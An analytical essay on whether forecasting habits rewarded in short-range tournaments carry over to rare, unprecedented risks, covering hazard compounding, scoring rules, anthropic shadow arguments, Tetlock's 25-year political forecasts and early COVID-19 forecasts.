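A hazard is the chance that something happens in a given year, provided it hasn't happened already. If the hazard *h* stays constant, the chance of getting through *T* years without the event is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The risk over the whole period is then

$$1-(1-h)^T$$

| Yearly hazard | Risk over three months | Risk over 74 years (2026 to 2100) |
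|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.25% | about 52% |
| 0.01% | 0.0025% | about 0.7% |

The first row implies that the event is slightly more likely than not by 2100, while the second implies a risk small enough to nearly ignore. Yet most readers would see both three-month forecasts as zero.

Suppose a tournament has 500 three-month questions, each about a separate danger with a true hazard of 1% a year. A worried forecaster says 0.25% every time, which is exactly right, and a calm one says 0.0025%. On average 1.25 of the events happen, and the worried forecaster can expect to finish ahead by a total of 0.0031 Brier points. Saying 50% instead of 55% on one ordinary question, about a coup that doesn't happen, improves a forecaster's score by 0.0525 points, about seventeen times as much.

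In 28% of such tournaments, none of the events happens and the calm forecaster wins. The organisers would need about 6,500 independent questions before the worried forecaster's expected lead reached two standard errors. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, point to the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It severely penalises forecasters who give too low a probability to an unlikely event that then happens. Using it would cut the number of questions needed to about 2,600, still more than five times the number in the imagined tournament.

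ACE had few questions about small risks, because its organisers picked questions that experts placed between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and his co-authors give "will more than 100 million perish in a nuclear war tomorrow?" as an example of a question too easy to be worth asking. A high rank in ACE is therefore almost no evidence about how well someone judges small risks. Tetlock and colleagues defend the superforecasting programme, but they too expect its power to improve judgments to "fall toward zero" as events become rarer, and they say nobody knows at what point the gains disappear.

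All this supports the view that the habits' reliability fades rather than reverses. For the habits to reverse, a tournament would have to penalise the correct view of small risks, but the worried forecaster's expected lead is tiny and positive. The worry that tournaments leave a bad habit uncorrected is harder to dismiss. Tournaments don't reward rounding an unfamiliar danger from 0.25% down to zero, but the average penalty is only about 0.000006 points per question, too small to break someone of the habit. If that person also says zero about 2100, when the true chance is 52%, the expected excess loss is more than a quarter of a point.

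Assuming a constant hazard makes short-range evidence look better than it is. A technology that doesn't exist yet poses no danger this quarter. If the hazard is zero today and only starts to rise in the 2040s, worried and calm forecasters would score the same even on a million questions about the next three months.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

Nobody can find the extinction of their own species in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on observed frequencies therefore systematically understate the probability of catastrophes that would leave no observers. If they are right, a forecaster who starts from the base rate will start with too low an estimate, especially for the deadliest events.

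Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives a simple model. Let *P* be the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in some period, and *Q* the chance that humans survive one. The probability that survivors find an eruption in their past is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

Ćirković sets *P*, the chance of an eruption, at 0.5 and *Q*, the chance of surviving one, at 0.1. Among 1,000 such planets, an eruption strikes 500 and kills everyone on 450, leaving 50 inhabited planets with an eruption in the record and 500 without. Survivors therefore find an eruption on 1 planet in 11, although the true chance was 1 in 2. Ćirković calls the ratio of the true chance to the observed rate, here 5.5, the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero.

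The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that survivors should multiply their estimates by 5.5. The planets example starts from a known risk and works out what survivors will see. A forecaster has to infer the risk from what survivors see, which includes the fact that anyone survived. *Against Anthropic Shadow* illustrates this with Russian roulette. Only a player whose gun didn't fire is alive to consider the result, but that player still has reason to believe they picked up the safer gun.

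Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival affects estimates of how common potentially fatal eruptions are in two ways, which cancel out. Long survival is evidence that such eruptions are rare. But given survival, each eruption in the record is evidence that they are more common than their recorded frequency, because histories with few eruptions are more likely to leave survivors.

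A made-up record of eleven periods with one survived eruption shows the cancellation, again with *Q* at 0.1. Compare the hypothesis that the chance per period is 1 in 2 with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 11. Life is about 281 times likelier to last eleven periods if the chance is 1 in 11. Given that it lasted, finding exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times likelier if the chance is 1 in 2. Dividing the first number by the second leaves odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of 1 in 11, which is the frequency in the record. The same holds for any record of *k* survived eruptions in *n* periods, whose probability is

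$$\binom{n}{k}(PQ)^k(1-P)^{n-k}=Q^k\binom{n}{k}P^k(1-P)^{n-k}$$

The factor for deadliness, *Q* to the power *k*, doesn't contain *P*. The rest is the formula for *k* heads in *n* tosses of a coin, so the best estimate of *P* is the observed frequency, as it is for a coin.

Thomas argues that people who couldn't have seen a fatal eruption are in no worse a position to judge how rare such eruptions are than people who could, though some readers will feel otherwise. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's geology from a safe distance. The Martian could have found a dead planet but didn't, and concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. A human with the same rock samples has the same evidence about eruptions and should draw the same conclusion. Thomas acknowledges that this argument depends on a contested view about how to reason from facts about who one is.

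The conclusion seems fairly robust to that dispute, though. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies this to a Cold War that carries either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction. A billion people live before the war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. A random person has a 0.5% chance of living after the war if the risk was high and a 45% chance if it was low. Living after the war therefore favours the low risk by 90 to 1, the same as the ratio of the two chances of survival, 90% and 1%.

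Correcting for survivorship doesn't always move an estimate far from the simple one. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the birth dates of planets to estimate how often cosmic disasters sterilise them, to avoid relying on Earth's survival. According to Thomas, their method gives an average of at least 2.5 billion years between such disasters, at 95% confidence. Using Earth's survival directly gives 4.5 billion years.

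Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, apply the constant-hazard model to our own species. If the yearly rate of extinction is *μ*, the chance of lasting *t* years is

$$e^{-\mu t}$$

*Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. Surviving that long would be about a million times less likely if the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000 than if it were negligible, so "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" all but rules out a risk that high. The paper concludes that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000, which comes to less than 0.1% between now and 2100.

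They also tested whether survivorship could have distorted these limits. In their simplest model, a species becomes able to study its past through a single chance event, and correcting for survivorship changes the limits by at most a factor of two. If extinction were frequent, the few species that learned to date fossils would have done so unusually early and would have only a short history to look back on. The correction becomes severe only if species take a very long and nearly fixed time to develop this ability, which the researchers find implausible.

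The survivorship premise is therefore weak. But these limits cover only natural dangers, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar guarantee exists for risks our ancestors did not face. We can infer a lot about the risk from asteroids from 200,000 years without extinction, but almost nothing about the risk from machines that did not exist during that time. A forecaster who uses that record as the base rate for extinction from AI is using a reference class that excludes the danger in question, and correcting the record for survivorship does not fix this. There is a separate dispute about which reference class would be better.

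### Experts who never raise the alarm

*Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) places the problem in the people who judge the evidence rather than in the evidence itself. It imagines a queen whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her vulcanologists study the lava and occasionally worry. Others secretly consult a rock labeled "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The queen punishes false alarms and promotes those who were confidently right. When the volcano erupts after five hundred years, only the vulcanologists who rely on the rock are left.

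The story is numerically plausible, since a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year leaves a 61% chance that the rock's prediction will be right for all five hundred years. Alexander adds that people who hear many experts agree will become more confident than the rock alone would justify, even though the experts have added nothing to the rock's prediction.

In another of Alexander's examples, a futurist who denies every predicted upheaval has the best Brier score of all. Mowshowitz, replying to Alexander, objects that the score would "explode" the first time such a change happened. This is true of the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, but much less true of the Brier score. If the volcano erupts, the rock scores 1, while an honest vulcanologist who gave the base rate of 0.1% scores 0.998. After five hundred years of honest forecasts,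 the vulcanologist would be ahead by about 0.002.

The Brier score does reward vulcanologists who can detect signs of an eruption. Suppose one of them forecasts a 30% chance whenever the sulphur smells wrong, and eruptions follow 30% of those warnings. Compared with the rock, whose forecast is always 0%, this vulcanologist scores 0.51 better on each eruption and 0.09 worse on each false alarm. The average gain is 0.09 per warning, even though most of the warnings are false. The queen drove out her good vulcanologists because she treated a 30% warning as a mistake whenever no eruption followed.

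Alexander's story is therefore a good description of institutions that count only false alarms, but not of ACE, which scored probabilities. His point about agreement applies to both. If a hundred superforecasters give a low risk of AI catastrophe because each started from the absence of precedent, their agreement shows that they share a starting point. Adding another hundred wouldn't make that starting point more reliable. Mowshowitz replies that someone who notices the common source can disregard the agreement, but readers of a published median often can't see the reasoning behind it.

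He suggests that the queen have several departments watch the volcano without talking to one another, and that she occasionally leave something strange-smelling beside it to see who reports it. With the smell, she can test without waiting for an eruption whether people still respond to warning signs.

### Theory as a substitute for precedent

In *The simulation manifesto*, Lustick and Tetlock (2021) argue that reasoning from past cases, whether it draws on deep knowledge of particular places or on global statistics, cannot solve the problem of anticipating rare, high-impact events such as sneak attacks and pandemics. This is a notable concession from Tetlock, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project. They favour computer simulations that combine initial conditions, chance and social-science theories of causation, so that researchers could replay history many times and see how a policy change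 affects outcomes.

The *Replication Materials for "The simulation manifesto"* use the 2013 election in Bangladesh as an example. They describe a platform for agent-based modelling, in which many simulated actors follow rules and react to one another. Its users simulated the country's politics to help the US government work out its policy that summer.

A simulation can produce an outcome that has never occurred, which a list of past cases can't do. But the outcome depends on the rules its builders put in. They can check the rules for an election against earlier elections, but they have much less to check a novel mechanism against. Whether the disaster appears may depend on whether they included the mechanism.

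Theory is more clearly needed for thinking of a new danger than for judging how likely it is. Nobody would think of a nuclear chain reaction by studying how often explosions had happened in the past. But once someone has described the danger, a forecaster can ask how often well-argued warnings of that kind have come true. Lustick and Tetlock want to combine the inside and outside views, so their argument shows that base rates are insufficient but gives no reason to think that forecasters would do better without them. The Good Judgment Project's CHAMPS KNOW checklist included both views, recommending models and wildcards alongside comparison classes.

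### The price of more alarms

A forecaster who stops asking for precedents will miss fewer new dangers but raise more false alarms. Nassim Taleb and his co-authors had dismissed superforecasting as useless for extreme risks. In reply, Tetlock and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate two things that are often confused in this dispute: how well a forecaster can tell real threats from harmless ones, and how suspicious the forecaster must be before raising an alarm. They illustrate the trade-off between misses and false alarms with hypothetical curves that loosely follow tournament results.

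| Real threats caught | Harmless cases that set off an alarm: superforecasters | Harmless cases that set off an alarm: ordinary forecasters |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Suppose governments examine 1,000 possible threats and 10 are real. With superforecasters, catching half of the real ones means 5 correct alarms and about 158 false ones. Catching nearly all of them means about 10 correct alarms and 891 false ones. If each of the 5 extra threats would end civilisation, the extra false alarms may be worth accepting. But that is a judgment about how to weigh false alarms against missed threats, and people can make it without changing any probabilities. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss exceeds *C*/*L*. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1% can therefore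 favour drastic measures without first arguing that it is 20%.

Missing a catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, which justifies a lower threshold for action. It is also a common reason for wanting the rewarded habits to reverse, but a weak one, because reversal requires that those habits make people worse at telling real unprecedented threats from imaginary ones.

Taleb's side can fairly reply that the curves come from questions with chances between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that the usual measure of skill becomes unstable, and eventually meaningless, for risks with fat tails, where rare extremes do most of the damage. Nobody had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters help with such risks. Tetlock's side answers that giving up on probabilities would not remove probability judgments from the debate. Taleb's side concedes that some alarms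 are frivolous, and dismissing an alarm as frivolous means judging it unlikely. Without some way to make that judgment, anyone with a vivid story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

People who worry about long-run risks may also be more prone to error when their forecasts will never be checked against outcomes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts over long horizons but not short ones. The researchers think this fits people who look for confirming evidence when they are less likely to get feedback. It also fits people who sincerely expect the risk to be near zero now and rise later, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that the long-range forecasts are too high.

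Conservative updating, the habit of revising a forecast a few percentage points at a time, is less vulnerable to this argument than it may seem. Tetlock and his co-authors ask what a prudent US president would have done differently after raising the estimated chance of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10%. The increase is only nine percentage points, but it makes the event ten times as likely and could justify a very different budget. Forecasters who make small revisions can therefore still change their minds substantially about rare events. The habit becomes dangerous when the evidence calls for a move from 10% to 90% within a week or two.

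### What each side should expect from the cases

The five cases ahead should come out differently depending on who is right. Four of them have outcomes to compare with the predictions.

| Case | If the habits reverse | If the habits carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Political forecasts over five to twenty-five years | People who lean towards the status quo do worse than people who expect upheaval | People who work from base rates stay ahead, though everyone becomes less accurate |
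| The first weeks of COVID-19 | People who anchor on earlier outbreaks and update in small steps end up far too low | The same people adjust quickly enough as cases accumulate |
| The nuclear chain reaction and failed warnings | Warnings with a worked-out mechanism come true much more often than sceptics expected | Most such warnings fail, so discounting them gives better scores overall |
| AI progress, 2022 to 2026 | Superforecasters underestimate progress by more than people who reason from how the systems work | Superforecasters match or beat those people |

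If the habits fade, neither column should fit well, and how someone reasons should be only weakly related to how accurate they were. In the AI row, "no change" can mean either that systems stay as capable as they are now or that they keep improving at the same rate. Someone who extrapolates a steep trend is still relying on the past, so a failure of forecasts that capabilities would stay the same wouldn't count against forecasts that the trend would continue.

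Forecasts of extinction from AI can't be scored against an outcome, so the test has to be indirect. Forecasters who disagree about the risk of extinction by 2100 can also answer questions about AI that resolve within a few years. If the rewarded habits make forecasts worse when a mechanism is new, the people who give high risks of extinction should do better on those questions. If the habits still help, the sceptics should do better. If the habits no longer matter, accuracy on the near-term questions should be unrelated to the forecast for 2100.

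## Political forecasts over five to twenty-five years

Coups, elections and border wars have happened many times before, so forecasting one decades ahead is hard mainly because it is so far in the future. If the habits rewarded on short-range questions make long-range forecasts less accurate, the effect should appear even for these familiar kinds of events.

The largest relevant collection of forecasts began in the late 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock started asking experts about the future of some sixty countries. He published the main results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, several years before the Good Judgment Project.

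### Experts compared with "more of the same"

Tetlock recruited 284 people, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who made about 28,000 forecasts. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position at the next election. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that participants rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock asked each expert about two countries inside their specialty and two outside it, so the same person could count as an expert on one question and a non-expert on another.

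Some questions looked 25 years ahead, but few ten-year deadlines and no 25-year ones had passed when the book came out. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) says that "long-term" in the book's results usually means three to five years, and "short-term" means one or two. Muehlhauser takes the scores below from the book. Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so lower is better. Discrimination measures how well forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't, so higher is better.

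| | Calibration error, short-term | Calibration error, long-term | Discrimination, short-term | Discrimination, long-term |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts | .023 | .026 | .027 | .021 |
| Non-experts | .024 | .020 | .023 | .021 |

All four calibration scores correspond to an average gap of about 14 to 16 percentage points. The experts' discrimination fell from roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter horizon to 13% at the longer one. Muehlhauser found this decline smaller than he had assumed from Tetlock's statement that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". The experts' discrimination was already low at the shorter horizon, and their small lead over non-experts had disappeared by the longer one.

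Gardner and Tetlock report in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple algorithms that predicted more of the same. Most experts would therefore have been more accurate over horizons of up to about five years if they had predicted more continuity.

### Foxes and hedgehogs at longer range

In the project, good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking, but little in their political views or qualifications. Tetlock borrowed an image from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling experts who applied one big idea to many subjects "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many small ideas and doubted grand theories "foxes". Hedgehogs were more confident and more likely to say "moreover", while foxes were more likely to say "however". Foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes better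 than the extrapolation algorithms, but hedgehogs did worse than both.

Hedgehogs seem to have fallen further behind foxes at longer range, although they should have caught up if the reversal argument applied to this trait. In a public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) reported that hedgehogs did worse than foxes "especially in long-term forecasts", and worse even than non-experts who followed the news. The talk's published summary adds that the foxes' success was greatest in the short term. These findings are compatible if everyone lost accuracy with distance and hedgehogs lost more. CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, also concludes from the book that foxes led at both ranges and that hedgehog experts were notably weak at long range. Neither summary gives the size of the gap at each horizon, so the conclusion that the gap didn't close is safer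 than the conclusion that it widened by much.

In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs' forecasts get worse as their knowledge grows, because they use it selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions. CXO Advisory attributes their poor scores to predicting too much change. Both explanations support the habits that short-range tournaments rewarded, especially expecting the status quo to continue. But someone could prefer many small ideas without using base rates, and vice versa.

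Hedgehogs did predict some dramatic changes correctly, including, by Tetlock's account, the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. He says they also made "a great many" failed predictions, among them a global depression, nuclear attacks by developing countries and a Dow Jones index of 36,000. He gives no count of either, so it is hard to say how many failed predictions they made for each correct one.

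The Brier score does limit how many false alarms a hedgehog can raise and still beat a fox. Suppose a hedgehog gives an 80% chance to each of several upheavals and a fox gives 5%. The hedgehog scores better by 0.8625 when an upheaval happens and worse by 0.6375 when it doesn't. To beat the fox overall, the hedgehog needs more than 42.5% of these predictions to come true, or fewer than about four false alarms for every three successes. A hedgehog who was right one time in five would score much worse than the fox, even though people might remember only the successes.

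The economist John Cochrane argues that Tetlock tested hedgehogs on the wrong task. In the *Cato Unbound* exchange, he distinguishes unconditional forecasts, such as next year's unemployment rate, from conditional ones, such as how much tax revenue a higher rate would raise. He thinks hardly anyone can make unconditional forecasts well, but that a few firm principles help with conditional ones. His main example is Milton Friedman, who said in 1968 that continued inflation would lead to stagflation instead of lower unemployment. Robin Hanson, another economist in the exchange, took up the question in *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011).

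Cochrane's distinction matters for long-run risks because arguments for catastrophe often claim that if people build a certain kind of system, it will behave in a certain way. A theorist could be right about how the system would behave and still be a poor judge of whether anyone will build it. But Friedman's success is weak evidence that hedgehogs are better at conditional forecasts in general, because Cochrane chose the example knowing how it turned out. A fair test would also score the conditional forecasts of hedgehogs whose principles were wrong.

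### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

In a 2015 book with Gardner, Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics ten years out beyond the "excruciatingly obvious". He later obtained some evidence when he, Karvetski and colleagues scored a set of 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from the original project, the last of which came due in 2022 (*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, 2024).

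Thirteen people made these forecasts in 1988 and another 34 in 1997. Each group judged 21 candidates for becoming a declared nuclear power, which required an official declaration and at least one verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Across both years, the researchers counted 15 people as proliferation specialists and nine as border specialists, based mainly on the forecasters' own accounts of their careers and publications. The others were well-educated generalists.

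The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, aiming for 5% to 25% of the outcomes to change over 25 years. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in change, including those on Sudan, Kosovo, and Russia and Ukraine.

They compared the forecasters with two rules. One always gave a 0% chance of change. The other gave every case on a topic the actual frequency of change by that deadline, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows average Brier scores.

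| Topic and horizon | Always 0% | Actual base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proliferation, 5 years | .02 | .02 | .03 | .02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | .10 | .09 | .06 | .03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | .12 | .10 | .08 | .05 |
| Borders, 5 years | .10 | .09 | .06 | .06 |
| Borders, 10 years | .13 | .11 | .07 | .07 |
| Borders, 25 years | .23 | .17 | .15 | .15 |

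On proliferation, predicting no change was as good as specialist judgment over five years but far worse over ten and 25. The first premise of the reversal argument implies this decline for a pure status-quo forecast. But the specialists who beat that forecast expected change only in some cases. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for generalists.

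Everyone's scores worsened over longer periods, partly because a larger share of cases had changed, which makes it harder for any forecaster to score well. Comparing scores with the base-rate rule allows for this. On proliferation, specialists' error was about two thirds lower than the rule's at ten years and half lower at 25. On borders, forecasters' error was more than a third lower at ten years but only about an eighth lower at 25. Judgment about borders therefore seems to have lost most of its value over the longer period, while knowledge about nuclear weapons kept much of it.

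Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what building a bomb requires much better than political scientists understand what causes borders to change. They also think a few questions could reproduce most of the specialists' judgments, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether its leaders believe its existence is under threat, and whether allies or sanctions could change their minds. These questions draw on details of each country, but they also define a narrower reference class than "countries that might build a bomb". The specialists' success is therefore evidence against applying one crude base rate to every case, but not against looking for a better comparison class, as the Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters to do.

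### How many alarms were false

The 25-year study includes counts of false alarms, which Tetlock's account of the hedgehogs lacks, but it groups people by expertise rather than style. Across all three horizons, proliferation specialists made 66 forecasts that gave a change more than a 50% chance, and 15 of them (23%) were false alarms. Generalists made 83 such forecasts, and 37 (45%) were false alarms. The specialists also missed fewer changes. Of their forecasts below 50%, 2% were for changes that happened, compared with 4% for generalists. On borders, the two groups' false-alarm rates were close, at 24% and 27%.

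These results are less solid than the number of forecasts implies. Every successful proliferation alarm concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea. The only evidence that specialists could spot change five years ahead comes from Pakistan, to which they gave an average probability of 58% in 1997, compared with 38% from generalists. The statistical tests use 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, but these aren't independent, because a country that tests a weapon within five years has also done so within ten and 25.

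Sceptics of long-range forecasting can also object that the questions were easy, since a newspaper reader in 1997 could have ruled out Sweden. The researchers reply that specialists kept their lead when they counted only the three countries that did test a nuclear weapon, when they added Iran, and when they then added Iraq, Syria and Libya. The first check is weak, because anyone who gives high probabilities will do well on a list of events that all happened. Including countries that never tested a weapon makes the comparison fairer. The specialists also kept their lead when the forecasts were scored against an imagined history in which Iran became a nuclear power and Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya followed.

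The researchers concede that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of success, and that the period was calm. The study shows that some political forecasts over 25 years can beat simple rules, but it provides little evidence of how common such subjects are.

### Leaning towards the status quo, and forgetting to compound

Over 25 years, the forecasters' average forecast was 6 percentage points above the actual rate of change for proliferation and 3 points below it for borders, although the researchers treat the border underestimate as statistically significant only at five years. Lowering every forecast would have moved the average closer to the actual rate for proliferation but further from it for borders. Since the horizon was the same for both topics, its length alone didn't determine whether leaning further towards no change would have helped.

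A more consistent error was raising probabilities too little for later deadlines. A constant 20% chance every five years, for example, compounds to 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Forecasters raised their probabilities by an average of 4 percentage points between the 5- and 10-year deadlines and another 8 between 10 and 25, but most who started at 10% or more should have raised them further. Proliferation specialists came closest to the compounded figures and were also the more accurate group.

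This is a drawback of staying close to the status quo and adjusting only slightly, without allowing for the length of the forecast period. Forecasters can avoid most of it by working from rates. Compounding a constant rate can also mislead, because the risk of a border war may rise sharply in one decade and fall in the next, though the researchers see no sign that it did so between 1997 and 2022.

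### The nuclear war that didn't happen

In 1997 the researchers also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. This question is closer to one about human extinction, because the event would be catastrophic and hadn't happened since 1945. Proliferation specialists gave an average of 5% for 10 years and 11% for 25, while generalists gave 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon in combat in either period, so the specialists scored better.

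Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the generalists' 0.73. A single outcome can't show whether the specialists understood nuclear deterrence better or the world was lucky.

The groups nearly agreed about the century to 2097, at 40% for specialists and 42% for generalists. The generalists again seem not to have compounded the risk. If the risk is constant, the specialists' 11% over 25 years becomes about 37% over a hundred, close to their 40%, while the generalists' 18% becomes 55%. Applying the formula to group averages is only approximate, but the groups may still disagree about the yearly risk despite agreeing about 2097. The same could happen with any question about a catastrophe by 2100.

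The results so far suggest that short- and long-range accuracy go together. Proliferation specialists, the group with better scores at five years, also had better scores at 25, and their accuracy declined more slowly than that of forecasts about borders. The researchers still raise the possibility of a trade-off, which is a form of the reversal argument. The best forecasters assumed fairly steady risks, so a sudden surge of events would hurt their scores most. The researchers suggest that these forecasters may have adapted to ordinary variation and be unprepared for a world where rare extremes dominate.

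### Why accuracy falls as the deadline recedes

The Good Judgment Project's platform offers much more data, though over a much shorter span. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from the project's unpublished fourth-year report to IARPA that plots accuracy against days left before a question closed. The accuracy measure, AUC, is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so 0.5 means no skill and 1 means perfect ranking. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters scored near 0.5, while superforecasters scored well above it and were roughly as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly beyond a year.

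The chart can't support much more than that, because the questions differ from one end to the other. Only questions open for more than a year can contribute forecasts made 375 days before closing, and most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting*, an online discussion of the review, a former prediction-market trader objects that the slope mainly reflects which questions the organisers asked. For example, the chart would be high and flat if the questions were about whether the sun will still exist, and low and flat if they were about coin tosses.

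Another commenter points to the passage of time, which also rewarded small, frequent updates in ACE. If an earthquake has a steady daily chance of happening that adds up to 30% over a year, a forecaster who knows these odds can expect a Brier score of 0.21 at the start. With a month left, the earthquake has either happened or has about a 3% chance of happening before the year ends, and the expected score is about 0.02.

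The 25-year study avoids much of this problem by asking about the same countries at three deadlines on the same day. It has only three points to work with, however, and the researchers go well beyond them by fitting a curve for the Brier score after *t* years:

$$\frac{1}{1+(t/\alpha)^{-\beta}}$$

Here *α* sets how soon forecasts lose accuracy and *β* sets the shape of the decline. On this curve, forecasts about borders become no better than always saying 50% soon after fifty years, while proliferation specialists still do better than that after a hundred. Always saying 50% is easy to beat when events are rare. Over 25 years, always saying 0% about proliferation scored better (0.12) than always saying 50% (0.25).

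### The missing reasons

None of these studies coded forecasters' written reasons and compared them with accuracy ten or more years later. *Expert Political Judgment* links foxes both to words such as "however" and to greater accuracy, but its evidence on accuracy comes mostly from forecasts of five years or less. The 25-year study didn't measure whether its forecasters were foxes or hedgehogs, because the researchers lacked the resources. The forecasters gave quick numbers, at about one country a minute, and the study's few opinion items concerned nuclear deterrence and whether power politics was ending.

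Older long-range forecasts don't fill the gap. Muehlhauser found that most lacked probabilities, a baseline for comparison or wording precise enough to judge. One 1964 forecast was only that "reliable" weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988. He commissioned a new evaluation of several hundred old forecasts, then advised against drawing major conclusions from it. The evaluation treated nearly every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, so it marked a 1975 forecast about the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985 as wrong by 13 years, because the stations already had them in 1972. He adds that even where one forecasting method beat another, few studies were designed in a way that could show why.

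Tetlock and colleagues quote a forecaster who wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that "powerful forces deter them". The forecaster singled out South Asia and North Korea, where sanctions would not overcome nationalism, and added that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. Both statements proved right. By the definitions used for the 2011–2015 tournament, this rationale would probably get full marks for "Causal Reasoning", which had a small negative weight there, and none for "Statistical Reasoning", since it gives no past frequency.

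The researchers picked this example after the outcomes were known, so it can't show that the weights change sign over 25 years. To show that, they would also need the reasons the specialists gave for their 15 false alarms, because the specialists may have named causes just as confidently in those cases.

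## The first weeks of COVID-19

In late January 2020, forecasters began answering questions about a new virus in China, many of which would resolve within weeks. Because the horizon was so short, their mistakes must have come mostly from how unusual the event was. Scientists already understood how respiratory viruses spread, but no coronavirus had caused a pandemic in living memory.

### A 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases

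On 28 January, when the latest count was 2,798 cases, Good Judgment Open asked in *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) what the World Health Organization (WHO) count would be on 20 March. The highest answer offered was "More than 200,000", about seventy times the latest count. On 21 February, when about 2,000 people had died, it asked for the death toll on 1 June in *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). The highest answer offered was "More than 5,500", a level the toll had passed by 15 March.

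Superforecasters answered a nearly identical question about cases for clients of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy. According to Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), on 20 February they put the chance of 200,000 or more cases at 3%. Winton Centre's *New blog*, from a Cambridge centre for risk communication, adds that two weeks later they saw no reason to change that forecast. Both accounts are second-hand, but the published forecasts are consistent with them. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reports that their probability for a total between 100,000 and 200,000 peaked at 96% in early March, leaving at most 4% for anything higher. On 13 March, a week before the deadline, they still gave only a 13% chance to more than 200,000 cases.

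WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) lists 75,748 confirmed cases worldwide on 20 February. WHO reported 234,073 on 20 March. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast of an event that happened, 3% gets a Brier score of 0.94 and 13% gets 0.76, where lower is better. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25.

### Metaculus users and epidemiologists

Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, mostly answered a different question: how many people would catch the virus before 2021, including those who never took a test. When the site first asked this on 19 January, the scale stopped at 100,000. When Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will be* (2020) closed on 10 February, users gave a 79% chance that the total would exceed that limit. This forecast was easier to make by then, because China and other countries had already confirmed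 almost 43,000 cases.

A second version, Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), had a scale that ran to a billion. When it closed on 28 March, the median forecast was 331 million infections, with a 29% chance of more than a billion. An extended version, Pablo's *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), eventually resolved at 1.22 billion. Metaculus users therefore expected an enormous pandemic by late March, but their median was too low by a factor of almost four. They did better at predicting the official count over a few weeks. In Tamay's *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus will be reported* (2020), they forecast 94,100 confirmed cases by 2 March, and the count was 89,197.

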